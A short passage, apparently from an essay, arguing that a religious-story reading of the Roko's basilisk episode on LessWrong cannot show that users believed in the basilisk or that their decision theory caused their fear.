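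Her interpretation doesn't depend on how many people were convinced. A community can borrow the form of a religious story while rejecting its conclusion, just as the reader of Joyce felt the force of a hell he didn't believe in. So the religious pattern can't show that LessWrong's users accepted the basilisk, or that their decision theory had anything to do with their fear.
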